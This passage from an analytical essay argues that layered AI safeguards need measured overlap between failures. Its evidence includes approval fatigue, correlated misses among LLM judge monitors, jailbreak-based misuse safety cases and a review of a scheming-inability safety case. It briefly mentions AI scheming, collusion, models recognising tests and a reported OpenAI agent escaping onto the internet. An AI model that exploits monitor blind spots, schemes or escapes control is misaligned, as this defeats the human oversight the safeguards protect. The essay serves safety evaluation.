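or about 9.6%. For every million harmless requests, the five layers would flag about 96,000, compared with 20,000 for a single layer. If the same traffic included 100 harmful requests and the layers caught them all, a person reviewing the flagged requests would find about one harmful request for every 960 harmless ones. (If the layers tend to flag the same harmless cases, the total is lower, but it can't fall below 2%.)

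People who meet too many false alarms may look for ways to avoid the safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files. Many agents run commands in a sandbox and, if it blocks legitimate work, ask the user for permission to run the command outside it. Repeated requests lead some users to switch the sandbox off entirely, which also removes its protection against dangerous commands.

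Other users leave the safeguard on but stop paying attention to it. Programs that run agents often ask for approval before each risky action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity told a US government consultation that this "approval fatigue" is a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

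In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how approval fatigue might affect safety. A guard program scores 125 actions that a coding agent might take and sends the riskier ones to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. If the guard sends every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends only 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones get through, even though the guard approves some of those itself.

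These rates are high because the guard is weak and Turan chose difficult cases. The simulation also assumes the fatigue that produces the result, so it doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study of human reviewers. The simulation does show that "send more cases to a human" can be bad advice if the human tires at roughly the assumed rate.

### How large the effects are

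One can reply, often correctly, that an extra layer usually helps and that these side effects are small. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (2004), Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema criticised managers who believe that a backup component halves the chance of failure, but agreed that a backup generally reduces it.

Recent evidence on AI agents also supports the reply. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) compared two safeguards on six models. A guardrail raised every model's score, by between 2.8 and 7.7 points, and wrongly blocked only 2 of the 429 cases that the models had originally passed. Adding safety instructions to the models' standing orders was less reliable. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points but lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3, a drop that could easily be chance. The benchmark doesn't show how knowing about a guardrail affects human reviewers.

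Bunn's reply to Sagan is the most useful, because it shows how much depends on numbers that nobody had measured. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. Although both versions include shirking, adding a third guard weakens the force in Sagan's version and strengthens it in Bunn's.

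More guards can also help one another. Bunn points out that guards who expect to lose may run away, while guards in a larger force may stand and fight. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer model of Sagan's argument. Adding guards made the simulated site less secure when the hiring let in infiltrators faster than managers could supervise the new staff. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not make the site less secure. That may be partly because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards always keep at least 55% of their effectiveness. The site recovered when the managers' capacity to supervise grew with the guard force.

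### Testing for harm

A developer can't settle the question for its own stack by pointing to someone else's guards or simulation. Bunn recommended using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already run, in which both sides carry weapons similar to those in laser tag. He wanted independent teams to design the tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. He also noted that guards know when a test is happening, which would tend to hide the problem.

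AI developers can avoid this difficulty by planting harmful cases in a reviewer's ordinary work without identifying them. In the example of the relaxed reviewer, the developer could compare the whole stack's miss rate with and without the filter, but would need about 8,000 planted cases in each condition for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%. Testing whether the reviewer stays equally careful is much easier, because about 75 cases in each condition would usually reveal a rise in the reviewer's own miss rate from 5% to 20%. Showing that this new rate was above 17%, the point at which the filter starts to do harm, would take about 1,000 cases that had got past the filter.

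*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also watching for a change in how often people accept an agent's proposals as they tire. Measuring this takes almost no effort, but a rising acceptance rate might also mean that the agent has improved, so the developer would still need some planted cases to tell which it is. The developer shouldn't wait for an accident to start looking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human review can deteriorate long before any particular failure gets through.

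The developer can use the same measurements to make the monotonicity claim falsifiable. Before installing the filter, it might predict that reviewers will still miss fewer than 10% of planted cases and that the filter will flag no more than 0.5% of harmless requests. It should commit to redesigning or removing the filter if either prediction fails. If reviewers then become careless, the developer can't blame somebody else, because it predicted that reviewers would stay careful.

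### From "not worse" to "good enough"

Suppose all the proof's assumptions hold. A developer might still argue that the new layer can't make the stack worse, that the stack is therefore better than before, and that the model is therefore safe to release.

The proof doesn't support either of the last two steps. It holds even for a filter that never blocks anything, and such a filter doesn't improve the stack. To show an improvement, the developer needs evidence that the filter catches harmful requests that the other layers miss. How many it catches depends on how much its failures overlap with theirs. Even with an improvement, the breach rate may still be above the developer's failure threshold.

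Reaching the last step can also cause harm, because the developer may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. Sagan calls this overcompensation, and his main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, so that the second would seal if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer initially supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold affected both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

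Sagan argues that the managers used the backup as a reason to launch in conditions they would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Other scholars instead blame pressure to launch or the way NASA had learned to accept small deviations.

An AI developer could make a similar mistake without any layer failing. Suppose a stack receives 1,000 harmful requests a year and lets through 2% of them, which makes 20 breaches. The developer adds a filter that halves the miss rate to 1%, decides that it can now offer a more capable model to many more people, and receives 3,000 harmful requests the next year. There are now 30 breaches, and each may be more serious because the model is more capable. The filter improved the stack, but the developer used it to justify a release that increased the overall risk. The proof compares the same model and the same requests with and without the filter, so it doesn't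 apply to a release that changes both.

### When the claim does no harm

It is sometimes reasonable to add a layer because "it can't hurt". Suppose an engineer writes a few lines of code that block exact copies of answers already known to be dangerous. The check runs after all the other layers and doesn't change their inputs. It takes almost no effort to build or run and has practically no false alarms. Reviewers don't rely on it, and the developer doesn't use it to argue for releasing the model. If the check is useless, very little is lost, and testing it thoroughly would probably take more effort than it is worth.

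This excuse is weaker for the fiftieth such check. If each has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% and they make their mistakes independently, fifty of them will flag almost 5% of harmless requests. Herley notes that most users seem to tune out when given overly long lists of security measures. A developer that doesn't test each small layer separately should therefore still test them together occasionally, and be willing to remove some.

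## Counting layers without measuring how far their failures overlap

A layer that does no harm may still add almost nothing, because it may stop only requests that the other layers would have stopped anyway. A list of layers doesn't show whether this is so, but a developer can still use the length of the list as evidence:

1. The developer announces that six layers protect its model, and perhaps gives a miss rate for one or two of them.
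2. Readers do the multiplication themselves. If each layer misses one harmful request in ten, they reckon, all six will miss one in a million.
3. Breaches turn out to be far more common than that.
4. The developer points out, truthfully, that it never mentioned one in a million.

The developer has gained trust from a figure that it never has to withdraw, because its readers supplied it.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates can understate the chance that they all fail by an enormous factor. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently and one in ten if they always fail together, but a developer could truthfully announce ten layers in either case.

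The developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by testing every layer on the same harmful requests and counting the misses the layers share. Researchers did something similar with ordinary software forty years ago.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. They expected the teams to make different mistakes, so the versions would rarely be wrong together. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals.

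*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this argument. Students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases.

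Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some programmers overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Using programmers from two universities didn't help, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both.

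Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, mostly on students with little professional experience, and they said that the result might not extend to other programs. The result also did not show that voting is useless. On every test case, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right, so a majority vote of all 27 would never have been wrong, although few projects could afford that many versions. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

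### Hard cases are enough

Programs can fail together even when their developers had no training or textbooks in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that it is enough for some cases to be harder than others.

Let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a program fails on it if we pick the program at random from all those that programmers might write. If we pick two programs separately, then

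P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what multiplication predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every case is equally hard, so two programs in this model fail independently only under that condition.

Suppose two safeguard layers screen 100 harmful requests. Both always catch the 80 easy ones, and each has an even chance of missing each of the 20 hard ones. Each layer misses about 10 of the 100, so multiplying their miss rates predicts one joint miss. But about a quarter of the hard requests, or five, will get past both layers, even if the layers share no code, staff or data.

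The formula assumes that the same cases are hard for both layers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a more general version, which replaces the variance with the covariance of the two layers' difficulties. If the requests that are hard for one layer are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than multiplying their failure rates predicts. A developer that wants a strong stack should therefore look for layers that fail on different cases.

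Ghanem adds that we can't safely infer how far two safeguards' failures overlap from who built them. Two independent companies may license the same model or train on the same public data, so somebody has to measure the overlap for each particular pair.

### One rule layer and four judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured several such pairs. The safeguards check the actions of AI agents, which can delete a company's database with a single command. One of the five layers is a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of a proposed action. The other four are judges, chat models that read the action and give a verdict. Three are Claude models and the fourth is GPT-5.5.

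Yang gave all five layers the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were labelled as actions a safeguard should block. The table shows how often two of the pairs of layers missed these 560. An action counts as caught if the layer sent it to a human for review.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
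| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

One of the judges missed 59 dangerous actions. The rules missed 7 of these, or 12%, about the same as their miss rate for dangerous actions in general. The other judge missed 29, or 49%, although it missed only 10.5% overall. It was nearly five times as likely as usual to miss an action that the first judge had missed.

The second judge was still useful because it halved the misses, but anyone who multiplied the two rates would have expected it to remove about nine in ten of them.

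Yang turns such results into an effective number of layers. This is the number of independent layers, each about as good as those in the stack, that would produce the joint miss rate that was actually observed:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges g is simply 0.105, so

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

On this measure, two judges are worth about 1.3 independent ones. The rules and the judge come to about 2.1.

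The measure can overstate the protection from two layers whose miss rates differ widely. Suppose one layer misses 50% of cases, another misses 5%, and the first misses everything that the second does. The first layer adds nothing, but n is about 1.6. Yang therefore reports the lowest value that n could take for each pair, which is 1.0 for these two judges.

Other combinations gave similar results. Under a stricter count, which treats actions sent to a human as misses, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1, and all four judges together were worth 1.65. A developer with four such judges could advertise four layers but have less protection than two independent layers of the same average quality.

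Yang added a fifth judge from a different company, China's DeepSeek, but its pairs with the other judges were also worth only about 1.3 layers. Yang couldn't establish why the judges' misses overlap. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method, and the rest doesn't prove that the judges share a particular blind spot.

### A better layer and the same stack

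Developers usually report how well a layer performs by itself, which can be a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang tested a pack of extra rules about cloud services. On the stricter count, the pack cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1%.

Yang then looked at what the rule layer contributed to each possible group of three judges. Among the actions the judges had missed, the layer caught the same ones with or without the pack. Almost all of the pack's new catches were in one set of actions, where all four judges had already caught every one. A developer could truthfully announce that its rule layer had improved by a fifth, even though the stack was no safer.

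By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, but it caught two or three of the actions each group of three judges had missed. The ordinary rule layer caught 17 to 28 of those missed actions, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

This was a single pack with fewer than twenty new catches, so other rules may well do better. But there is a general reason to check. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in programs that back each other up, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

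### When a human gets the case

A layer in Yang's study could allow an action, block it, or send it to a human for review. The GPT-5.5 judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, the other judges each sent between 2 and 17, and the rules sent 3.

Yang had no human reviewers, so it was unclear whether these actions counted as caught. Counting them as misses instead changed five conclusions:

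- The GPT-5.5 judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, so the most accurate judge became an ordinary one.
- Its failures had seemed to overlap least with those of the other judges, but now overlapped about as much as theirs did with each other.
- It had seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three judges missed. Eight of these were escalations, which left 13.
- Pairs of judges from different companies had seemed to have a clear advantage over pairs from the same company. The advantage halved.
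- Stacks that combined rules with a judge had significantly outperformed pairs of judges in 6 of 12 comparisons, and now did so in all 12.

Yang calls all five reversals, which is a little strong for the last two, where only the size or reliability of an effect changed. But in all five, the lenient count favoured the judge that deferred most often.

The right way to count escalations depends on what the reviewers do with them. If reviewers stopped 80% of the actions that the GPT-5.5 judge escalated, the judge's miss rate would be about 3%, but it would be 9.8% if nobody read the escalations and the actions went ahead. A developer that chooses the counting rule after seeing the results can make a layer that often escalates look excellent, so it should either fix the rule beforehand or publish both figures. Including the reviewers in the test would be better still.

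### How far the measurements reach

People or models wrote Yang's test cases in advance, and nobody searched for actions that both layers miss, as a real attacker would. The figure of 2.1 layers is therefore weak evidence of how well the stack would protect against someone who studies it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did test seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker. In every case where the data were conclusive, breach rates estimated from testing the layers separately were lower than the rate measured for the whole stack.

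Yang is the study's only author and also wrote the earlier technical reports on the rule software. The software's developers had used two of the three sets of actions to improve the rules. On the third set, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions, so a layer can be fairly independent and still be weak. Three of the four main judges came from one company. When Yang tried actions from another research team, the failures of the rules and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

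The good result for the rules also rests on few cases. There were only 7 joint misses among 560 actions, so the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The evidence that the judges' failures overlap is much stronger, because Yang found overlap in every pair of judges and again in a later collection of verdicts that used fixed versions of the Claude models.

A developer who objects that measuring overlap is impractical is right when failure rates are extremely low. If three layers each miss 1% of cases, multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of one in a million, and confirming that would take about three million harmful cases with no joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that subjective arguments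 aren't strong enough to do so either. A developer that can't measure the joint miss rate therefore shouldn't let readers assume it is one in a million.

Finding out whether two layers overlap badly is far easier. Yang collected the three Claude judges' verdicts with 642 calls to the models and did the analysis on a laptop. A large developer has much more than this at its disposal. If it runs 10,000 known jailbreaks past its classifiers, as Anthropic did, it can send the few that get through to its offline monitor and publish how many the monitor flags. When a developer gives the number of layers and leaves out the overlap, it has usually chosen to do so. (Some developers may measure it and keep the result to themselves.)

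### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

It is harder to measure the overlap between methods for making future AI systems want the right things, because some of the conditions in which they might fail haven't occurred yet. Dung and Mai therefore tried to work it out by argument. They took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions would give each a real chance of failing:

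- Developers are unwilling to pay the extra cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Systems carry over the lessons of their safety training in dangerous ways.

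Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another on ratings from an AI system that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, which are all those on the list except unwillingness to pay and collusion. A company that combined the three techniques could count three layers, but one of these conditions might defeat them all.

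Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a system that is only pretending. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model, and doesn't depend on a judge. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation. It threatens every technique except Scientist AI, a proposal for systems that explain the world without pursuing goals, but such systems would probably perform considerably worse.

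They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the other techniques do. Yang's crude list of patterns is a small example of this.

The argument is sensible, but as Dung and Mai acknowledge, it rests on analysis rather than measurement. Their table doesn't estimate how likely each condition is, so five shared weaknesses could matter less than one. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. In places the text and the table disagree. The text says iterated amplification, in which a human splits up tasks for weaker AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither.

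The entries in Dung and Mai's table would also be hard to refute. A technique counts as vulnerable if it has a "non-negligible chance" of failing under a condition, and even many successes under that condition might not show that the chance is negligible. The table is useful for deciding which overlaps to test first, but it can't show that a stack is safe.

### What a count of layers commits a developer to

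The claim "We have six layers" fails all four questions. It specifies only the number of layers, which no attack can change. If the failures of two layers turn out to overlap almost completely, the developer can still truthfully say it has six. The developer also has not said how much overlap would delay a release.

After a breach, the developer may admit that its layers' failures overlap and say that it never assumed they were independent. This is an evasion if the developer goes back to quoting the number of layers, but it repairs the claim if the developer publishes a joint miss rate that others can check, tells people who relied on the number of layers that the stack is weaker than they had reason to think, and treats overlapping layers as one when it next decides whether to release a model.

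Yang sets a good example on the first three questions. Yang wrote down two standards for deciding whether the rules and the Claude judges were independent before collecting new verdicts from the judges, but after a first analysis of older ones, so the test wasn't blind. The results failed the stricter standard. They met the looser one, but so did a pair of judges that plainly fail together, and Yang had said in advance that this would disqualify it. Yang reports that independence "was not established" and lists six other conclusions that Yang drew and then withdrew. The fourth question doesn't arise for Yang because no release depended on the outcome, but it would for a developer that used the same test to decide whether its stack was good enough.

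## How to state a layered-safety claim that could turn out false

A developer might say, "Our layered safeguards make misuse very difficult." No breach could refute this claim or a bare count of layers. But the developer can replace each phrase with one that other people can check.

### Rewriting one sentence

All the numbers in this version are invented.

| Original words | Term | Testable version |
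|---|---|---|
| "Our layered safeguards" | Stack | Refusal training, real-time classifiers and an offline monitor, as customers of the public product get them |
| "make" | Period | The year after release |
| "misuse" | Harm | Usable answers to at least ten of twelve questions about one kind of weapon, which outside specialists write and keep sealed |
| "very difficult" | Attacker | Anyone with a science degree and no weapons training |
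| | Budget | 150 hours, $2,000 and five accounts |
| | Threshold | An attacker has less than a one-in-twenty chance of success |
| (nothing) | Counting | An outside firm tests sixty such people before release and sixty more six months later, and publishes the number of successes |
| (nothing) | Consequence | If anyone succeeds, the developer withdraws the claim and blocks the whole subject within a day, until sixty new testers have failed |

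Some of the claim's wording is meant to rule out particular excuses. The stack is defined as whatever customers get, so a breach counts even if a fault had switched off the classifiers. The description of the attacker doesn't mention skill with language models, so the developer can't dismiss a tester for being good with prompts. The developer's own monitor isn't used to count breaches. If the developer also wants to cite the monitor's figures, it first has to measure how well the monitor detects planted cases.

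If all sixty testers fail, the 3/n rule supports the limit of one in twenty. If the true chance were exactly one in twenty, we should expect three successes, so a single success doesn't show that the limit is wrong. Seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time at that rate, so they would refute the claim. One to six would leave it possibly true but unsupported. With one success in sixty, for example, the developer can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 8%.

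The developer should still act after a single success, because it no longer has the evidence that justified releasing the model. A developer would be rash to accept these terms unless it believed that a tester's true chance of success was far below one in twenty. Even if that chance were one in a hundred, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of sixty testers would succeed.

A public jailbreak could refute the claim more directly. Suppose somebody posts one in March, and the outside firm gives it to ten new testers who fit the description. If eight of them get the answers within the budget, that refutes the claim before the next round of sixty.

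This is Herley's advice to name the conditions, applied to a whole stack. It doesn't explain why the limit should be one in twenty rather than one in five or one in a thousand. To justify a particular limit, the developer has to connect how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards with the harm that would follow.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that can make this connection. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

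In May 2025, researchers from Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues). The paper sets out to support the claim that an imaginary AI assistant doesn't add more than a stated amount of expected harm. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

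The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm, and testers try to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. Each tester's results give a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled for that tester after a given number of hours.

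Account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer measures their effect separately. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever one would have been banned, the developer tells the tester and adds a time penalty. Another team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them to longer periods.

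Next comes the uplift model, which turns effort into risk. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the second case contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, which is presumably a misprint.)

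The safeguards enter through p. If an attacker without safeguards in the way makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so

p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but makes it later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

In this invented example, experts expect 20 attempts a year and $500 million of damage from each success. Four in five attackers give up after 30 days, and the rest continue for 200. Without safeguards, an attacker makes two requests a day. Testers need an extra day and a half per request to get past the safeguards, so each request takes two days instead of half a day. After 200 days, an attacker has therefore got only as far as he would have in 50 days without safeguards.

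| | Chance after 30 days | Chance after 200 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 15% | 0.92 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.12 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.08 successes a year, or $40 million of expected damage. Without safeguards the figure would be $440 million. If the developer has set its threshold at $50 million, it may release the assistant with the safeguards but not without them.

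### Responding before the risk passes the threshold

Safeguards may get weaker after release, as more people look for ways round them. The imaginary developer therefore makes three commitments. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps testing while the assistant is in use, and its testers may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as a criminal could. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access if necessary.

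Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden collapse, in which a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless at a chosen moment. Attackers begin at random times, and the risk rises gradually because they still need time to carry out their plans. Under the example's settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough. The researchers call the month an arbitrary stand-in and say it would be much too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

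The month starts when the developer identifies the problem. If nobody at the company learns of the jailbreak for ten weeks, a response that takes another month will come too late, even with the example's settings. Testing therefore has to continue after release.

### Where the example is weakest

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Some of the model's weaknesses matter more than others to whether the claim could turn out false.

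The most serious problem concerns the experts' estimates. The uplift is proportional to both a and D, and hardly anyone has data on either. In the invented example, 40 attempts a year instead of 20 would raise the uplift to $80 million, over the threshold, even with the same test results. Conversely, if a new jailbreak raised the estimated uplift to $200 million, the developer could bring it back to $40 million by persuading its experts that there are only 4 attempts a year. To prevent this, the developer should record the estimates before testing and, if it changes them, show the result under both the old and the new ones.

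The model also holds the number of attempts fixed, even when simulating a universal jailbreak. That seems wrong, since news of a working jailbreak could easily encourage people who otherwise wouldn't have tried. The model also assumes that an assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An assistant that helped attackers do more damage per success would raise D, which the model holds constant.

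Taken literally, the formula also has the attacker keep using the assistant however slow it is. If the safeguards are strong enough, this makes him less likely to succeed than an attacker without the assistant. A real attacker would then stop using it. The developer should therefore use the higher of the two chances of success, with the assistant or without it. Otherwise, it may calculate that releasing the model makes the world safer.

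The safety case also depends on two claims outside the model. The first is that only one path to the harm matters. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply if there are many paths, or if a few answers are enough to enable the harm. The second is that the safeguards stay in place. They support this by citing the developer's commitments and arguing that an outsider is unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. But a developer can switch off a layer by mistake, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms, so a real safety case would need regular checks of where each layer is running.

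The example is still a large improvement on "very difficult". The testers' curves could turn out worse than the developer assumed, or the developer could miss its one-month deadline. Outsiders could recognise either failure if the developer published the figures. They would find it much harder to refute the final estimate of harm, and a developer shouldn't present that estimate as if the tests had measured it.

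### The UK principles

The example follows five steps that the UK government's institute had proposed in February 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer should:

1. State what its safeguards have to achieve, preferably with the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have third parties either collect the evidence or assess it.
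4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify the decision.

The institute also sees value in having outsiders critique the justification and in publishing a redacted version. It provides a template of questions for developers and expects to update its advice as the field advances.

The order is useful because the developer states the requirement before it collects the evidence. The second step is also useful because it separates three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop people who can use the model from getting harmful results, access safeguards keep attackers away from the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. A developer that sorted its measures this way would be less likely to present six measures as six barriers.

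The five steps don't include a pass mark, so a developer could follow them all and then decide that whatever it had found was sufficient. The AI Security Institute later recognised a problem of this kind. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks what developers should measure and what thresholds they should set for a given level of risk, and offers the example safety case as one possible answer.

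### What outside reviewers found

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they may overlook gaps that an outsider would notice. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested how many problems outsiders could find in a safety case published by Google DeepMind. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

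A scheming AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that such a system could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. This argument has the same logical form as a layered-safety claim, though it concerns scheming rather than misuse by users.

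The reviewers found that the main claim was broader than the argument for it. In the safety case diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, and the abstract says only that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of it. Someone who read only the diagram might think the claim also covered harm from human misuse. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm of any origin, but they found little evidence for that assumption.

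Google DeepMind also didn't define severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The safety case limited the claim to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months, but didn't tie this to anything measurable. Meanwhile, its engineers would be trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe, because customers want them.

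The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage does, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That one case is enough to show that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent severe harm, but it is weaker evidence about scheming, since causing harm by accident and causing it deliberately may require different abilities.

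The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. A developer that tests safeguards with a fixed set of questions faces the same gap between test results and actual use.

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They could not have found any of this without it. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release, which may be too harsh if it was research. A company can easily prevent this uncertainty by stating which decision depends on the argument.

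### OpenAI's call for safety cases

Eight days after an OpenAI agent escaped onto the internet in September 2026, the company proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

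The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes with models from the training run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Monitors should have high recall, meaning they catch most bad actions, and a serious alert should automatically pause the run. The guidelines don't apply to models in use, whether inside or outside the company.

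OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with "specific blocking thresholds", but it doesn't appear to set those thresholds. The Indian Express reports no figure for them, or for how high recall has to be. A developer could therefore adopt the guidelines, choose its own figures and keep them private.

OpenAI's August 30-minute rule for serious alerts was more definite because it had a scope, a deadline and a consequence. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol.

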